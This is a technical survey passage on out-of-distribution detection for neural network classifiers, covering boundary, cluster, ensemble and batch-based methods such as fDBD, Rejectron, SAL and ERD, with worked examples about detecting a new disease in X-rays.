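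Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much high confidence away from the training data worsens OOD detection. They trained 18-layer networks on each of five image collections and tested them on the other four. Class probabilities gave an average AUROC of 0.884, and a density fitted to the networks' features gave 0.926. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to confident extrapolation and to ambiguous known inputs. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, up to a perfect score, to overlap between known and OOD features, assuming that the fitted density is accurate. Most of these test collections differ obviously from the training data, so the proportions may not hold for a new class that resembles the known ones.

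### Scores based on boundaries

The simplest boundary score uses the softmax function, which turns a network's class scores f_k(x) into probabilities:

s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k(x), where p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

Roughly speaking, if the threshold lets 95% of known inputs pass, a novel input is detected only if it lies closer to a boundary than 95% of known inputs do. The score therefore relies on novel classes falling between known ones.

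Uncertainty scores also mistake ambiguous images for novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, and Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much less certain about these than about other known images. The AUROC for distinguishing them from images of novel classes was only about 0.6. The opposite error, accepting unfamiliar inputs as known, can be worse. One language model classified how pairs of sentences relate with 96% accuracy on familiar data. It was so confident on two other collections of sentence pairs that uncertainty scores accepted more than 90% of them at a threshold that accepted 95% of known pairs.

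A second approach measures the distance to the boundary directly. In pixel space, this distance may be a poor indicator of novelty, because the boundary is close to known images too. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and searched for the nearest boundary in up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly with each new direction, and for an ordinarily trained network the changes needed to cross the boundary were hard to see in all of them. Training on deliberately altered images moved the boundaries away and flattened them, and differences in training mattered more than the architecture or the accuracy. Paiton and colleagues did not test novel classes, but their results suggest that a cutoff on pixel distance would depend heavily on how the network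 was trained.

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, measure the distance in the space of the last hidden layer instead. The final layer is linear, so the surface on which the predicted class m ties with another class c is flat, and its distance from the features z is

D(z, c) = |(w_m − w_c) · z + (b_m − b_c)| / ‖w_m − w_c‖,

where b_m and b_c are constants that the network learns. This is a lower bound on the distance to the region where the network predicts c, because c must also beat all the other classes there. For the nearest boundary it is exact, and overall Liu and Qin measured an error of less than 1.5%.

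"Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector" found that known inputs tend to lie farther from the decision boundaries than OOD inputs, but that this distance also grows as features move away from the mean μ of the training features. Its detector, fDBD, therefore takes the distance D(z, c) from an input's feature vector z to the boundary between its predicted class m and another class c, and divides it by ‖z − μ‖. It averages this ratio over all classes c other than m and flags inputs with low averages as OOD.

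In the two-class example, with the inputs themselves as features, this ratio is |x₁|/‖x‖. It equals 1 at a known centre and 0.32 at (2, 6). Only about 8% of known inputs have a lower ratio, so dividing the boundary distance by the distance from the mean reveals a class that the boundary distance alone misses. At (6, 0) the ratio is 1, the highest possible value, so the detector still accepts the point.

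Liu and Qin's detector reached an average AUROC of 0.942 with CIFAR-10 as the known data, compared with 0.901 for the softmax score. The OOD images were house numbers, scenes and textures, so the result is evidence about detecting far-OOD inputs.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) reports much larger gains on some data. Its method searches for counterfactuals, which are nearby points that the network assigns to a different class. It replaces D(z, c) with the distance from z to a counterfactual of class c, and still divides by ‖z − μ‖. On the same kinds of OOD images, with CIFAR-100 as the known data, the better of the paper's two search methods reached an average AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.82 for fDBD. With CIFAR-10, the two were nearly equal, at 0.935 for the new method and 0.932 for fDBD, and the new method did worse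 on textures and on one of the two scene collections.

Stoica and colleagues attribute the jump from 0.82 to 0.97 to a more exact measurement of the distance to the boundary, but that can hardly explain so large a gain if Liu and Qin's estimate was already within 1.5%. A likelier explanation is that both search methods use nearest neighbours, so the score also depends on where the known data lie. Suppose, for simplicity, that the counterfactual in the two-class example is the centre of the other class. The normalised distance is then 2 at a known centre, but 1.05 at (0, 6), 1.14 at (2, 6) and 1.33 at (6, 0). All three novel centres now score well below the known centres, including the one that the true boundary distance cannot detect.

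Boundaries can also help create artificial outliers for training. *BOOD* (2025) selects the known features that need the fewest small steps to cross a boundary, and pushes them across. In the example, this would produce outliers around the vertical axis between the two clusters. These could help the network recognise an unseen class at (0, 0), but they would not train it to be less confident at (6, 0).

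### Scores based on clusters

Cluster scores ask how far an input is from known data, regardless of where the boundaries run. The Mahalanobis score fits a normal distribution to the features of each class, with a mean μ_c for each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all of them:

s(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a given distance count for more in directions where known features vary little. In the example, Σ is twice the identity matrix, and the score is 20 at (0, 6), 18 at (2, 6) and 8 at (6, 0). A threshold of 6 flags all three points and at most 5% of known inputs.

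The score presupposes that each class forms a single ellipsoid and that all the ellipsoids have the same shape and orientation. If a known class formed a ring, its mean would lie in the empty middle, and a novel input there would get a score of zero. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem by using the distance to the k-th closest training example:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

The nearest-neighbour score assumes no shape for the known classes, but it needs enough training examples to cover every part of them, as do the gap results of Garov and Chaudhuri. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, Liu and Qin report an average AUROC of 0.942 for nearest neighbours, the same as for their boundary score, and 0.870 for the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score was the best on one collection of scenes, at 0.979, and by far the worst on another, at 0.684.

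Li and colleagues tried to cover both kinds of failure by adding a boundary score (softmax) to a cluster score (Mahalanobis). The combined score helped some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on images of plants and animals or on novel ImageNet classes. Both scores fail where the features of novel classes coincide with those of known classes.

### Why ordinary ensembles agree on novel inputs

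Another way to use boundaries is to train several networks independently and flag the inputs on which they disagree. If M networks assign class probabilities p₁, …, p_M to an input, a common measure of disagreement is

H((p₁ + … + p_M)/M) − (H(p₁) + … + H(p_M))/M,

where H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k is the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. The result is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities, even if each is unsure. With two classes, it is largest when half the networks are certain of one class and half are certain of the other. ERD uses a different measure, the average difference between the outputs of each pair of networks.

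Disagreement between networks reveals a novel class only if their boundaries diverge where that class lies. In the example, two networks disagree at (2, 6) only if one of their boundaries passes to the right of that point. A straight line through the origin does so if tilted 20° from the vertical. Its error rate on the known classes is 9.2%, against 7.9% for the vertical line, so the training data are only weak evidence against it. But each network minimises the same loss on the same data, and nothing in this process favours the tilted line. Disagreement is even less likely at (6, 0), because no straight line that separates the known classes well can put this point on the left-hand side.

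Țifrea and colleagues trained small networks on two-dimensional data from different random starting weights and obtained "strikingly similar" boundaries. In their experiments with ensembles of five image classifiers, pairwise disagreement gave an average AUROC of 0.86. This was no better than the 0.87 they got from the entropy of the averaged prediction, which mostly reflects closeness to a shared boundary.

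Networks with very different weights can still behave alike. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) found that networks with the same architecture correctly classified similar sets of images at every stage of training, even when each was trained on a different sample from the same distribution. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble* (2024), two networks with different starting weights and separately sampled training subsets had closely matching features on both known and OOD inputs.

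Larger networks may agree even more. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, cites a theoretical result that, under suitable training conditions, infinitely wide networks converge to the same function from any random start. He suggests wide networks behave like ensembles whose members have already been averaged, though he calls the link to the theory speculative. When he sorted 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and averaged each group's predictions, larger groups disagreed less with one another on images of house numbers, and detection slowly got worse. In a separate test with handwritten digits, wider networks also disagreed less, but their AUROC on pictures of clothing rose slightly. A detector needs more disagreement on novel inputs than on known ones, and this can remain true while both amounts shrink.

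More training data can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues point out that uncertainty about a network's weights vanishes as examples of the known classes accumulate, even though novel classes remain just as possible. In their experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, a detector based on this uncertainty became less accurate as the training set grew.

Independently trained networks are not always this similar. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that they vary widely in how well they detect OOD inputs, and that combining them helps substantially. This is compatible with the other results, since averaging several noisy scores can improve detection even if the networks agree on most labels. But *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks for graph-structured data kept agreeing under a shift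 that increased their errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes, for networks that stand in for engineering simulations, that the disagreement formula does not compare an input with the training inputs. Each application therefore needs its own check of whether an ensemble disagrees on unfamiliar inputs.

### Making the classifier sensitive to distance

Some classifiers do lose confidence far from their training data. A radial basis function network computes each class score as a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples x_l:

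f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ ‖x − x_l‖²).

Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, and so is every class score. All K classes then have nearly equal probability. Hein and colleagues prove that each probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.5 is enough, and making A a thousand times larger raises this only to 3.6. The guarantee is useful only if distance between raw inputs reflects similarity, which is doubtful for photographs. Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to obtain such a result for a class of neural networks.

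One method for images adds noise images to the training data and trains the network to give every class equal probability on them. The network still had high confidence near the noise images, so a second version searches around each one for the point where confidence is highest and trains on that point. This version also lowered confidence on some unrelated image collections, but it may not do so on an X-ray of a new disease, which looks nothing like noise.

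A third remedy constrains the network so that its features preserve distances between inputs. If h(x) denotes the features of x, the aim is to ensure that

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

for some positive constants L₁ and L₂. The lower bound prevents different inputs from collapsing onto the same features, which addresses the overlap that Pearce and colleagues hold responsible for most of the lost AUROC. Two methods of this type are SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), whose output layer becomes less certain away from the training features, and DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), which fits a density to the features. Both need only one network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) suggests combining a few such networks to add the diversity of an ensemble, and lists this among the open research questions.

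With such a constraint, known and novel inputs that are at least τ apart remain at least L₁τ apart in feature space, where a nearest-neighbour score can use the gap. But the constraint also preserves irrelevant variation that can hide a new class. For example, X-rays of two patients with the same known pneumonia may differ more, pixel by pixel, than an X-ray of the new disease differs from its closest known match.

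## What an unlabelled batch containing the new class adds

A detector trained only on known classes has no data on where a new class will appear. But if the new disease has already reached the hospital, comparing the week's unlabelled X-rays with the training images can show where the new class lies before anyone has labelled a case. In this section, an input is OOD if it comes from the new class's distribution, which may overlap with the distribution of the known classes.

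### Turning detection into classification

Let p₀(x) be the density of known inputs, p₁(x) the density of novel ones, and π the novel share of the batch. If the known inputs in the batch follow the same distribution as the training data, the batch has density (1 − π)p₀(x) + πp₁(x). Dividing by p₀(x) gives

p_batch(x) / p₀(x) = (1 − π) + π · p₁(x) / p₀(x).

As long as π is above zero, the left-hand side rises exactly when p₁(x)/p₀(x) rises, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest p₁(x)/p₀(x) catches the most novel inputs for any given false-alarm rate. The best test for telling the batch from the training data is therefore also the best test for telling novel inputs from known ones. A developer can learn this test without knowing π, by training an ordinary classifier to separate the training inputs from the whole batch.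 *Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009) introduced this argument, and *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) developed it further.

In the earlier example, the known inputs are normally distributed around 0 and the novel class around either 2 or −2. A learner with only known inputs cannot tell these two cases apart. If a tenth of the batch is novel and centred on 2, the batch is 1.64 times as dense as the known data at 2, but only 0.90 times as dense at −2. Ranking inputs by this ratio gives the best possible AUROC, 0.92, whichever side the novel class is on.

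The batch helps even more when the new class lies in the middle of the known data. If the novel inputs also centre on 0 but have a standard deviation of only 0.1, flagging inputs with low density under the known classes gives an AUROC of 0.06, because the novel inputs look more typical than most known ones. The density ratio gives 0.94, because the novel inputs nearly double the batch's density at 0. Blanchard and colleagues point out that ranking inputs by low density under the known classes is optimal only if the novel class is spread evenly over the region where known inputs occur.

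### How many examples this takes

Suppose a rule flags a share F of known inputs and misses a share M of novel ones. It then accepts a share

A = (1 − π)(1 − F) + πM

of the batch. For a fixed false-alarm rate F, the rule that accepts the least of the batch also misses the fewest novel inputs. But any error in A grows by a factor of 1/π when converted into M. If a learner's rule accepts 0.01 more of the batch than the best rule, it misses 10 percentage points more of the novel class when π is 0.1. When π is 0.01, it could miss the whole class.

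Blanchard and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for families of rules with finite VC dimension v. With m training inputs and n batch inputs, the learned rule's miss rate exceeds the best in the family by at most

(c/π)(ε_m + ε_n), where ε_k = √((v log k + log(1/δ)) / k),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here c is a constant that does not depend on the data. The false-alarm rate may exceed its limit slightly, by an amount that also shrinks as the samples grow. Apart from the logarithms, halving π takes four times as many examples of both kinds to keep the same bound.

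A new class is hard to detect when it makes up only a small share of the batch. Suppose a rule flags 5% of X-rays from known classes and 80% of those showing a new disease. In a batch of 1,000 without the disease, it flags about 50 images, give or take 7. If 10 of the images show the disease, it flags 57 or 58 on average, which could easily be chance. If 100 show it, the rule flags about 125.

Blanchard and colleagues tested the method on 18 standard data sets, using smooth density estimates instead of neural networks. They compared it with a detector based on known density alone and with three hybrids of the two, ranking the five methods from 1 (best) to 5 on each data set. The last column gives the batch method's AUROC on "splice", which has 60 features. The known-density detector scored 0.415 on the same data set.

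| Novel share of batch | Average rank, batch method | Average rank, known density | AUROC of batch method on splice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 4.28 | 0.935 |
| 0.2 | 3.83 | 3.28 | 0.702 |
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.630 |
| 0 | 4.39 | 1.89 | 0.523 |

The batch method was clearly better when half the batch was novel and clearly worse when none of it was. For shares in between, the differences were not statistically significant. Some of these batches held fewer than ten novel examples, so the results for small shares partly reflect small samples. Batches helped most on data with many features, probably because novel inputs are less evenly spread in such data.

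When π is zero, the batch and the training data have the same distribution, and a classifier can't tell them apart better than chance. The hybrids guard against this by adding artificial points to the batch, spread evenly over the input space. In a batch without novel inputs, the artificial points make the classifier flag regions where the known classes have low density. If the batch contains enough real novel inputs, these outweigh the artificial points. The hybrid that added half as many artificial points as there were real ones had the best average rank, 2.28, at a novel share of 0.1.

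### How much of the batch is new

Ranking inputs does not require knowing π, but the hospital may also want to know how many patients have the new disease. Even unlimited data may not be enough to determine this. Suppose X-rays show one of three patterns, A, B or C. Known diseases produce A and B equally often. The new disease produces C half the time, and otherwise looks exactly like a known disease.

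| | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known diseases | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| New disease | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Batch with 20% new disease | 45% | 45% | 10% |

The batch would look the same if 10% of patients had a new disease that always produces pattern C, or if all of them had a single new disease that produces the three patterns in these proportions. It therefore shows only that at least 10% of patients have a new disease.

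To make π identifiable, Blanchard and colleagues require that the novel distribution contain no share of the known one. In other words, it must be impossible to write p₁ as γp₀ + (1 − γ)q for any distribution q and any γ above zero. The new disease fails this condition with γ = 0.5. In general, the smallest novel share that fits the data is

π* = 1 − min p_batch(x)/p₀(x),

where the minimum runs over the region where known inputs occur (strictly, it is an infimum that ignores sets of probability zero). In the example, this is 1 − 0.45/0.5 = 0.1.

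The novel share can sometimes be identified even when the known and novel distributions overlap. If known inputs are normally distributed around 0 and novel ones around 2, with equal spread, p₁(x)/p₀(x) approaches zero far to the left, so π* equals the true share. But if both distributions centre on 0 and the novel one has twice the standard deviation, the ratio never falls below one half. A batch with 20% novel inputs then cannot be distinguished from one with 10% drawn from a different novel distribution.

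With finite samples, any rule gives a lower bound on π. Since M cannot be negative, the equation for A implies

π ≥ 1 − A/(1 − F).

The rule that flags 125 of 1,000 X-rays accepts 87.5% of the batch and 95% of known images, so the new class's share, π, is at least 0.079, before allowing for sampling error. The true share in that example was 0.1. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper bound holds for all continuous distributions, so a batch can provide evidence that a new class is present but can never rule one out. For example, if the new class were the known distribution with an extremely rare kind of image removed, a batch drawn entirely from it would almost certainly look like an ordinary batch.

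The lower bound also limits the share of alarms that are false. In the example, 45 of the 125 flagged images (36%) show known diseases. Using 0.079 in place of the unknown π gives an upper limit of 37%, again before sampling error. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (2021) studies how to keep the expected share of false alarms below a chosen target. One simple solution with a proven guarantee divides the target by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m for a batch of m inputs. For 1,000 inputs, this reduces a target of 10% to 1.3%, and the paper describes the solution as unsatisfactory.

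### Why a flexible network defeats the plain method

A large neural network can separate the batch from the training set without learning anything about the new disease. The two sets share no images, so the network can memorise which images belong to which set. It then flags every image in the batch, known or novel, and none in the training set. With A = 0 and F = 0, the lower bound becomes π ≥ 1. The guarantee of Blanchard and colleagues avoids this mistake because its ε terms are large for such a network, but these large terms also make the guarantee uninformative.

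One remedy for memorisation is to restrict the family of rules. A straight line cannot memorise thousands of points, but it also cannot isolate a small cluster in the middle of the known data, and the guarantee only compares the learned rule with the best one in the family. Blanchard and colleagues show that if the family grows suitably with the sample, the learned rule approaches the best possible rule as the amount of data grows without limit. A rule learned from a single week of X-rays may still fall far short of it.

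Positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier from examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture, often relies on a known π. Solving the equation for A gives the miss rate without any labelled novel inputs:

M = [A − (1 − π)(1 − F)] / π.

For the rule in the example, this gives (0.875 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1 = 0.2, the correct miss rate. For a network that has memorised both sets, it gives −9, which is impossible for an error rate. Non-negative positive-unlabelled learning (nnPU) keeps the corresponding estimate from falling below zero during training, so further memorisation brings no apparent gain. But the estimate still depends on π. If the hospital assumed a share of 0.2 instead of the true 0.1, it would estimate a miss rate of 0.575 for the same rule, and if it assumed 0.05, it would estimate −0.55.

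Another option is to keep the flexible network and regularise its training, for example by stopping early, before the network has fitted every label. Țifrea and colleagues compared this approach with nnPU on batches in which half the images were novel, and gave nnPU the true share of novel images. The table shows AUROCs for three image collections, each split into known and novel classes.

| Collection | nnPU with known π | Early-stopped batch classifier |
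|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Neither method was reliable across all three, although half of each batch was novel. nnPU performed near chance on CIFAR-100 even though it was given π.

### Rejecting inputs on which classifiers can disagree

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use the batch to decide which predictions to withhold. They study yes-or-no questions, such as whether a lung scan is abnormal. The correct answer for a given scan doesn't change between training and testing, but the test scans may come from any distribution. A disease absent from training fits this setting if its scans count as abnormal.

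Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier h on the labelled data. It then searches the same family for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible. It rejects every test input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search on the rest until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. Each round rejects more than this fraction, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Searching for disagreement avoids the problem that independently trained networks tend to agree on novel inputs.

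The proof assumes that the family contains the correct classifier f. Since f agrees with h on the training data, it is one of the candidates in every search. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs not yet rejected, f would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm could not stop. The algorithm also never rejects a training input. New inputs from the training distribution resemble the training inputs, so when the family is simple enough, the algorithm rejects few of them.

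For a family of VC dimension d, with n training and n test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues set

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm then rejects at most a fraction ε of inputs from the training distribution, and it accepts and misclassifies at most a fraction 2ε of later test inputs. For intervals on a line, which have VC dimension d = 2, with δ = 0.01, 10,000 training inputs and 10,000 test inputs, the limits are 13% for rejections and 26% for errors. With a million of each, they fall to 1.5% and 3.1%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families, any learner needs training and test sets whose sizes are both proportional to d/ε². Ordinary learning, where training and test inputs come from the same distribution, needs only about d/ε.

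The theorem does not limit how many test inputs the algorithm rejects, because the whole batch might be unfamiliar. The share of the test distribution that it rejects exceeds the share of the training distribution that it rejects by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. The guarantee weakens when labels contain errors. If the best classifier in the family is wrong on a fraction η of inputs, no method can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below the order of √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%.

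A second version, URejectron, needs no labels. It looks for two classifiers in the family that agree on the training inputs and disagree on many test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case. URejectron rejected mostly capitals, and the classifier was accurate on the remaining letters. But both versions work only if the family is limited. If the family included networks that could fit any labels, some classifier would agree with h on every training input and disagree on every test input, and Rejectron would reject the whole batch.

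### Separating candidates by their gradients

SAL (Separate And Learn), the method Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) propose in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, picks out likely outliers from the batch and then trains a detector on them. It starts with a classifier trained on the known classes. For each batch input, it treats the classifier's predicted label as correct and computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how training on that input would change the network's weights. It subtracts the average gradient of the training data from each of these gradients, then finds the direction along which the resulting vectors have the largest sum of squared projections. Each input's score is its own squared projection onto this direction. Inputs that score above a threshold become candidate outliers, while about 95% of known inputs score below it. SAL then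 trains a second classifier to distinguish the candidates from the labelled known data.

Du and colleagues prove that the first step makes few errors under two main conditions. Some classifier must achieve a low loss on the known classes, and the gradients of the batch must differ sufficiently from those of the known data. When novel inputs are rarer, their gradients must be larger to produce the same difference. The bound on missed outliers also contains a term proportional to √(d/n)/π, where d is the number of weights and n the number of labelled images. Modern image classifiers often have many more weights than training images, so the theorem provides little direct information about them.

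The condition on gradients excludes novel classes that the classifier confidently assigns to a known class. With a softmax classifier, the gradient for the predicted label shrinks to zero as the classifier becomes certain of that label. In the example with two known clusters at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), the final layer's gradient has a length of about 4.2 at (0, 6), where the classifier is undecided, but 0.05 at a known centre and 0.00005 at (6, 0). SAL's first step would therefore miss a compact new class at (6, 0), although an ordinary classifier could easily distinguish a batch containing that class from the training data.

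In experiments with CIFAR-100 as the known data, Du and colleagues mixed 10% outliers into each batch, using images of house numbers, textures or scenes, and tested on outliers from the same collection. With thresholds that let 95% of known images pass, SAL mistook 1.9% of outliers for known images on average, compared with 7.8% for an earlier method that also used the batch and 43% for the best detector trained on known classes alone. On textures, SAL's first step missed 30% of the outliers and wrongly selected 3.7% of the known images, so about a third of the candidates would be known images. The second step made up for these errors, and the final detector reached an AUROC of 0.987. These outliers differ obviously from CIFAR-100, so the experiment measures how well SAL detects far-OOD data of a kind already present in the batch.

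### When the batch differs in other ways

All these methods learn from the batch they receive. A detector trained on this week's X-rays may miss another disease that arrives next month, and if only two patients have the new disease this week, the batch may contain too little evidence to find it. Comparing the batch with the training set also reveals differences that have nothing to do with a new class. If the known inputs in the batch have density p₀′ instead of p₀, the ratio becomes

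(1 − π) · p₀′(x)/p₀(x) + π · p₁(x)/p₀(x).

Suppose influenza pneumonia accounts for 10% of the training images but 30% of the known cases in a winter batch, and 10% of the batch shows the new disease. The ratio for influenza images is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. For an image that resembles the other known diseases, the first term is 0.9 × 0.7/0.9 = 0.7. To rank above influenza, such an image must be more than 20 times as probable under the new disease as under the known ones. A new X-ray machine could cause even more false alarms, because it may change every image in the batch.

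Rejectron is less sensitive to such changes because it uses labels. It accepts images from the new machine if every classifier in its family that fits the training data gives them the same diagnosis. When the task is to name the disease, these classifiers have no label for a new disease, so they may agree on a known diagnosis and Rejectron may accept the images. For the influenza cases, the hospital could give influenza images more weight in the training set until their share matched that in the batch. This requires a classifier that can estimate the share of influenza correctly even though the batch also contains an unknown disease.

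## Why the new class is fitted before the mislabelled points

ERD, the method of Țifrea and colleagues, teaches each network a different wrong diagnosis for a new disease so that the networks don't agree on a known one. It does this without knowing which images show the new disease. This works only if each network learns the wrong diagnosis for the new disease before learning it for the known diseases in the same batch. In this section, an input is OOD if its class is missing from the training labels. The theorem behind ERD also requires the new class to have its own clusters.

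### One arbitrary label for the whole batch

ERD needs a network that already classifies the known classes well, its training set, a validation set of further labelled images, and the unlabelled batch. It has five steps:

1. Choose one of the known labels at random, call it c, and assign it to every image in the batch.
2. Copy the trained network and fine-tune the copy on the training set and the relabelled batch together.
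3. Track the copy's accuracy on the validation set, and keep the weights from just before this accuracy starts to fall.
4. Repeat with a different label for each further copy. The default is three copies.
5. Flag the inputs on which the copies disagree.

Suppose the hospital knows five diseases and has 2,000 labelled X-rays of each. This week's batch contains 180 images of each known disease and 100 of the new one. If c is "influenza", the label is correct for 180 images and wrong for the other 720 images of known diseases. These 720 are the mislabelled points. No label on the list is correct for the 100 images of the new disease, so "influenza" is no worse for them than any other label.

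Ideally, the first copy learns to call the new disease influenza and still diagnoses every known disease correctly. A second copy, trained with the whole batch labelled "tuberculosis", calls the new disease tuberculosis, so the two copies disagree only on the new disease. If training stops too soon, both copies still give the new disease the original network's diagnosis, and they agree everywhere. If training runs too long, each copy memorises its own label for the whole batch, and they disagree on known diseases as well.

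The network fits the new images before the mislabelled ones, even though the mislabelled ones outnumber them by seven to one. Each mislabelled image lies among about 2,000 correctly labelled training images of the same disease, so to fit the wrong label, the network has to distinguish that image from its close neighbours. The training set contains no images of the new disease, so none of its labels directly contradict the label the new images have in the batch.

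When the network begins to fit the wrong labels, it also starts to give label c to some validation images, so the validation set shows when this happens. Țifrea and colleagues note that other regularisation, such as weight decay, could also prevent memorisation. They prefer early stopping because one training run covers all possible stopping times, while other methods need a new run for each setting.

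### Measuring disagreement

If M networks assign class probabilities p₁, …, p_M to an input x, its ERD score is

s(x) = 2/(M(M − 1)) · Σ_{i≠j} ½ Σ_k |p_{i,k}(x) − p_{j,k}(x)|,

where p_{i,k} is the probability that network i gives to class k. The inner expression is the total variation distance between two networks' predictions. The outer sum counts each pair of networks in both orders, so the score runs from 0 for identical predictions to 2 when every pair of networks is certain of different classes.

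Many ensemble methods instead average the networks' probabilities and compute the entropy of the result, which doesn't distinguish networks that disagree from networks that are all uncertain. Suppose one network gives an X-ray a 100% probability of showing influenza and another gives it a 100% probability of showing tuberculosis. The average is 50% for each disease, the same as if both networks had given each disease 50%. The entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, in both cases, but the disagreement score is 2 in the first and 0 in the second.

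Averaging the networks' predictions can make a known image look more novel than an unseen one. If five networks each put all their probability on a different label, the entropy of their average is log 5, or 1.61. If all five spread their probability equally over ten classes for a known image, the entropy is 2.30, so that image looks more novel. This problem should be worst when there are many known classes. Țifrea and colleagues compared entropy with disagreement on the same five-network ERD ensembles, using house numbers as the novel inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, entropy gave an AUROC of 0.92 and disagreement 1.00. With the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, entropy gave 0.36, which is worse than guessing, and disagreement again gave 1.00.

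### A theorem about label errors

Țifrea and colleagues justify the order of fitting with a theorem that Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved about label errors in general. It makes these assumptions about the data:

- There are n inputs, each a vector of length 1, in K clusters. Every input lies within ε of its cluster's centre, which also has length 1.
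- The clusters are balanced: each contains between c_low · n/K and c_up · n/K inputs, for two positive constants.
- Each cluster has one true label, though a class may have several clusters. The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, at least δ apart.
- The centres of clusters with different labels are at least 2ε apart.
- In each cluster, at most a share ρ of the inputs carry a wrong label, and ρ ≤ δ/8.
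- The clusters are tight: ε is at most a constant times δλ²/K².

The quantity λ measures how well the network can tell the cluster centres apart. Let C be the matrix whose rows are the centres, φ the activation function of the hidden units, and g a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Then λ is the smallest eigenvalue of

Σ = (CCᵀ) ⊙ E[φ′(Cg) φ′(Cg)ᵀ],

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. If two centres coincide, λ is zero.

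The network has one hidden layer and a single numerical output, vᵀφ(Wx). Its output weights v are fixed, half at 1/√k and half at −1/√k, where k is the number of hidden units. Training changes only the weights W, which start as independent standard normal numbers. The value φ(0) and the first two derivatives of φ must be bounded. The network must be wide, with k at least a constant times K²‖C‖⁴/λ⁴, where ‖C‖ is the largest singular value of C. Training uses plain gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size proportional to K/(n‖C‖²).

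Under these conditions, after

T = constant × ‖C‖²/λ

steps, the output is closest to the true label for every input within ε of any cluster centre. This includes the training inputs with wrong labels. The probability of success is at least 1 − 3/K¹⁰⁰ − Ke^(−100d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The bounds on ε, k and T leave out logarithmic factors.

Țifrea and colleagues apply the theorem to ERD by counting c as the true label of any cluster formed by the new class and treating only the mislabelled known images as errors. At the stopping time, the network then gives label c to the new class and the correct label to every known image. The result covers all inputs near the cluster centres, so it also applies to later images of the same new disease.

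We can see how separation affects the stopping time and the required width by taking two clusters and the simplest activation, φ(z) = z. If the inner product of the centres is r, then λ = 1 − r and ‖C‖² = 1 + r. The stopping time is proportional to (1 + r)/(1 − r), which is 3 for r = 0.5 and 99 for r = 0.98. Between the same two values of r, the required width grows much faster, from 144 hidden units to about 98 million, leaving out the constant.

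### Why the network fits label errors slowly

The proof follows how one step of gradient descent changes the network's outputs. Let f be the vector of outputs on all training inputs and y the vector of their labels. The Jacobian J has a row for each input, which contains the derivatives of that input's output with respect to every weight. A step of size η changes the weights by −ηJᵀ(f − y), which changes the outputs by about −ηJJᵀ(f − y). The remaining error is then

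(I − ηJJᵀ)(f − y).

Each step multiplies the remaining error along a singular direction of J by 1 − ηs², where s is the singular value for that direction. Errors therefore shrink faster along directions with larger singular values.

Suppose first that all inputs in a cluster are identical. They then have identical rows in J, so any change to the weights moves all their outputs by the same amount. The network can therefore learn only patterns that assign one value to each cluster. The true labels form such a pattern, but label errors mostly don't, because they give different labels to inputs in the same cluster.

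Labelling errors shift a cluster's average label. If the true label is −1 and 10% of the inputs are labelled 1, the average is −0.8. The output for the whole cluster converges to −0.8, which is still closest to −1. In general, a share ρ of errors moves the average by at most 2ρ, because all labels lie between −1 and 1. The proof allows another 2ρ for incomplete training, for a total of 4ρ. The condition ρ ≤ δ/8 keeps this total within half the gap between neighbouring labels.

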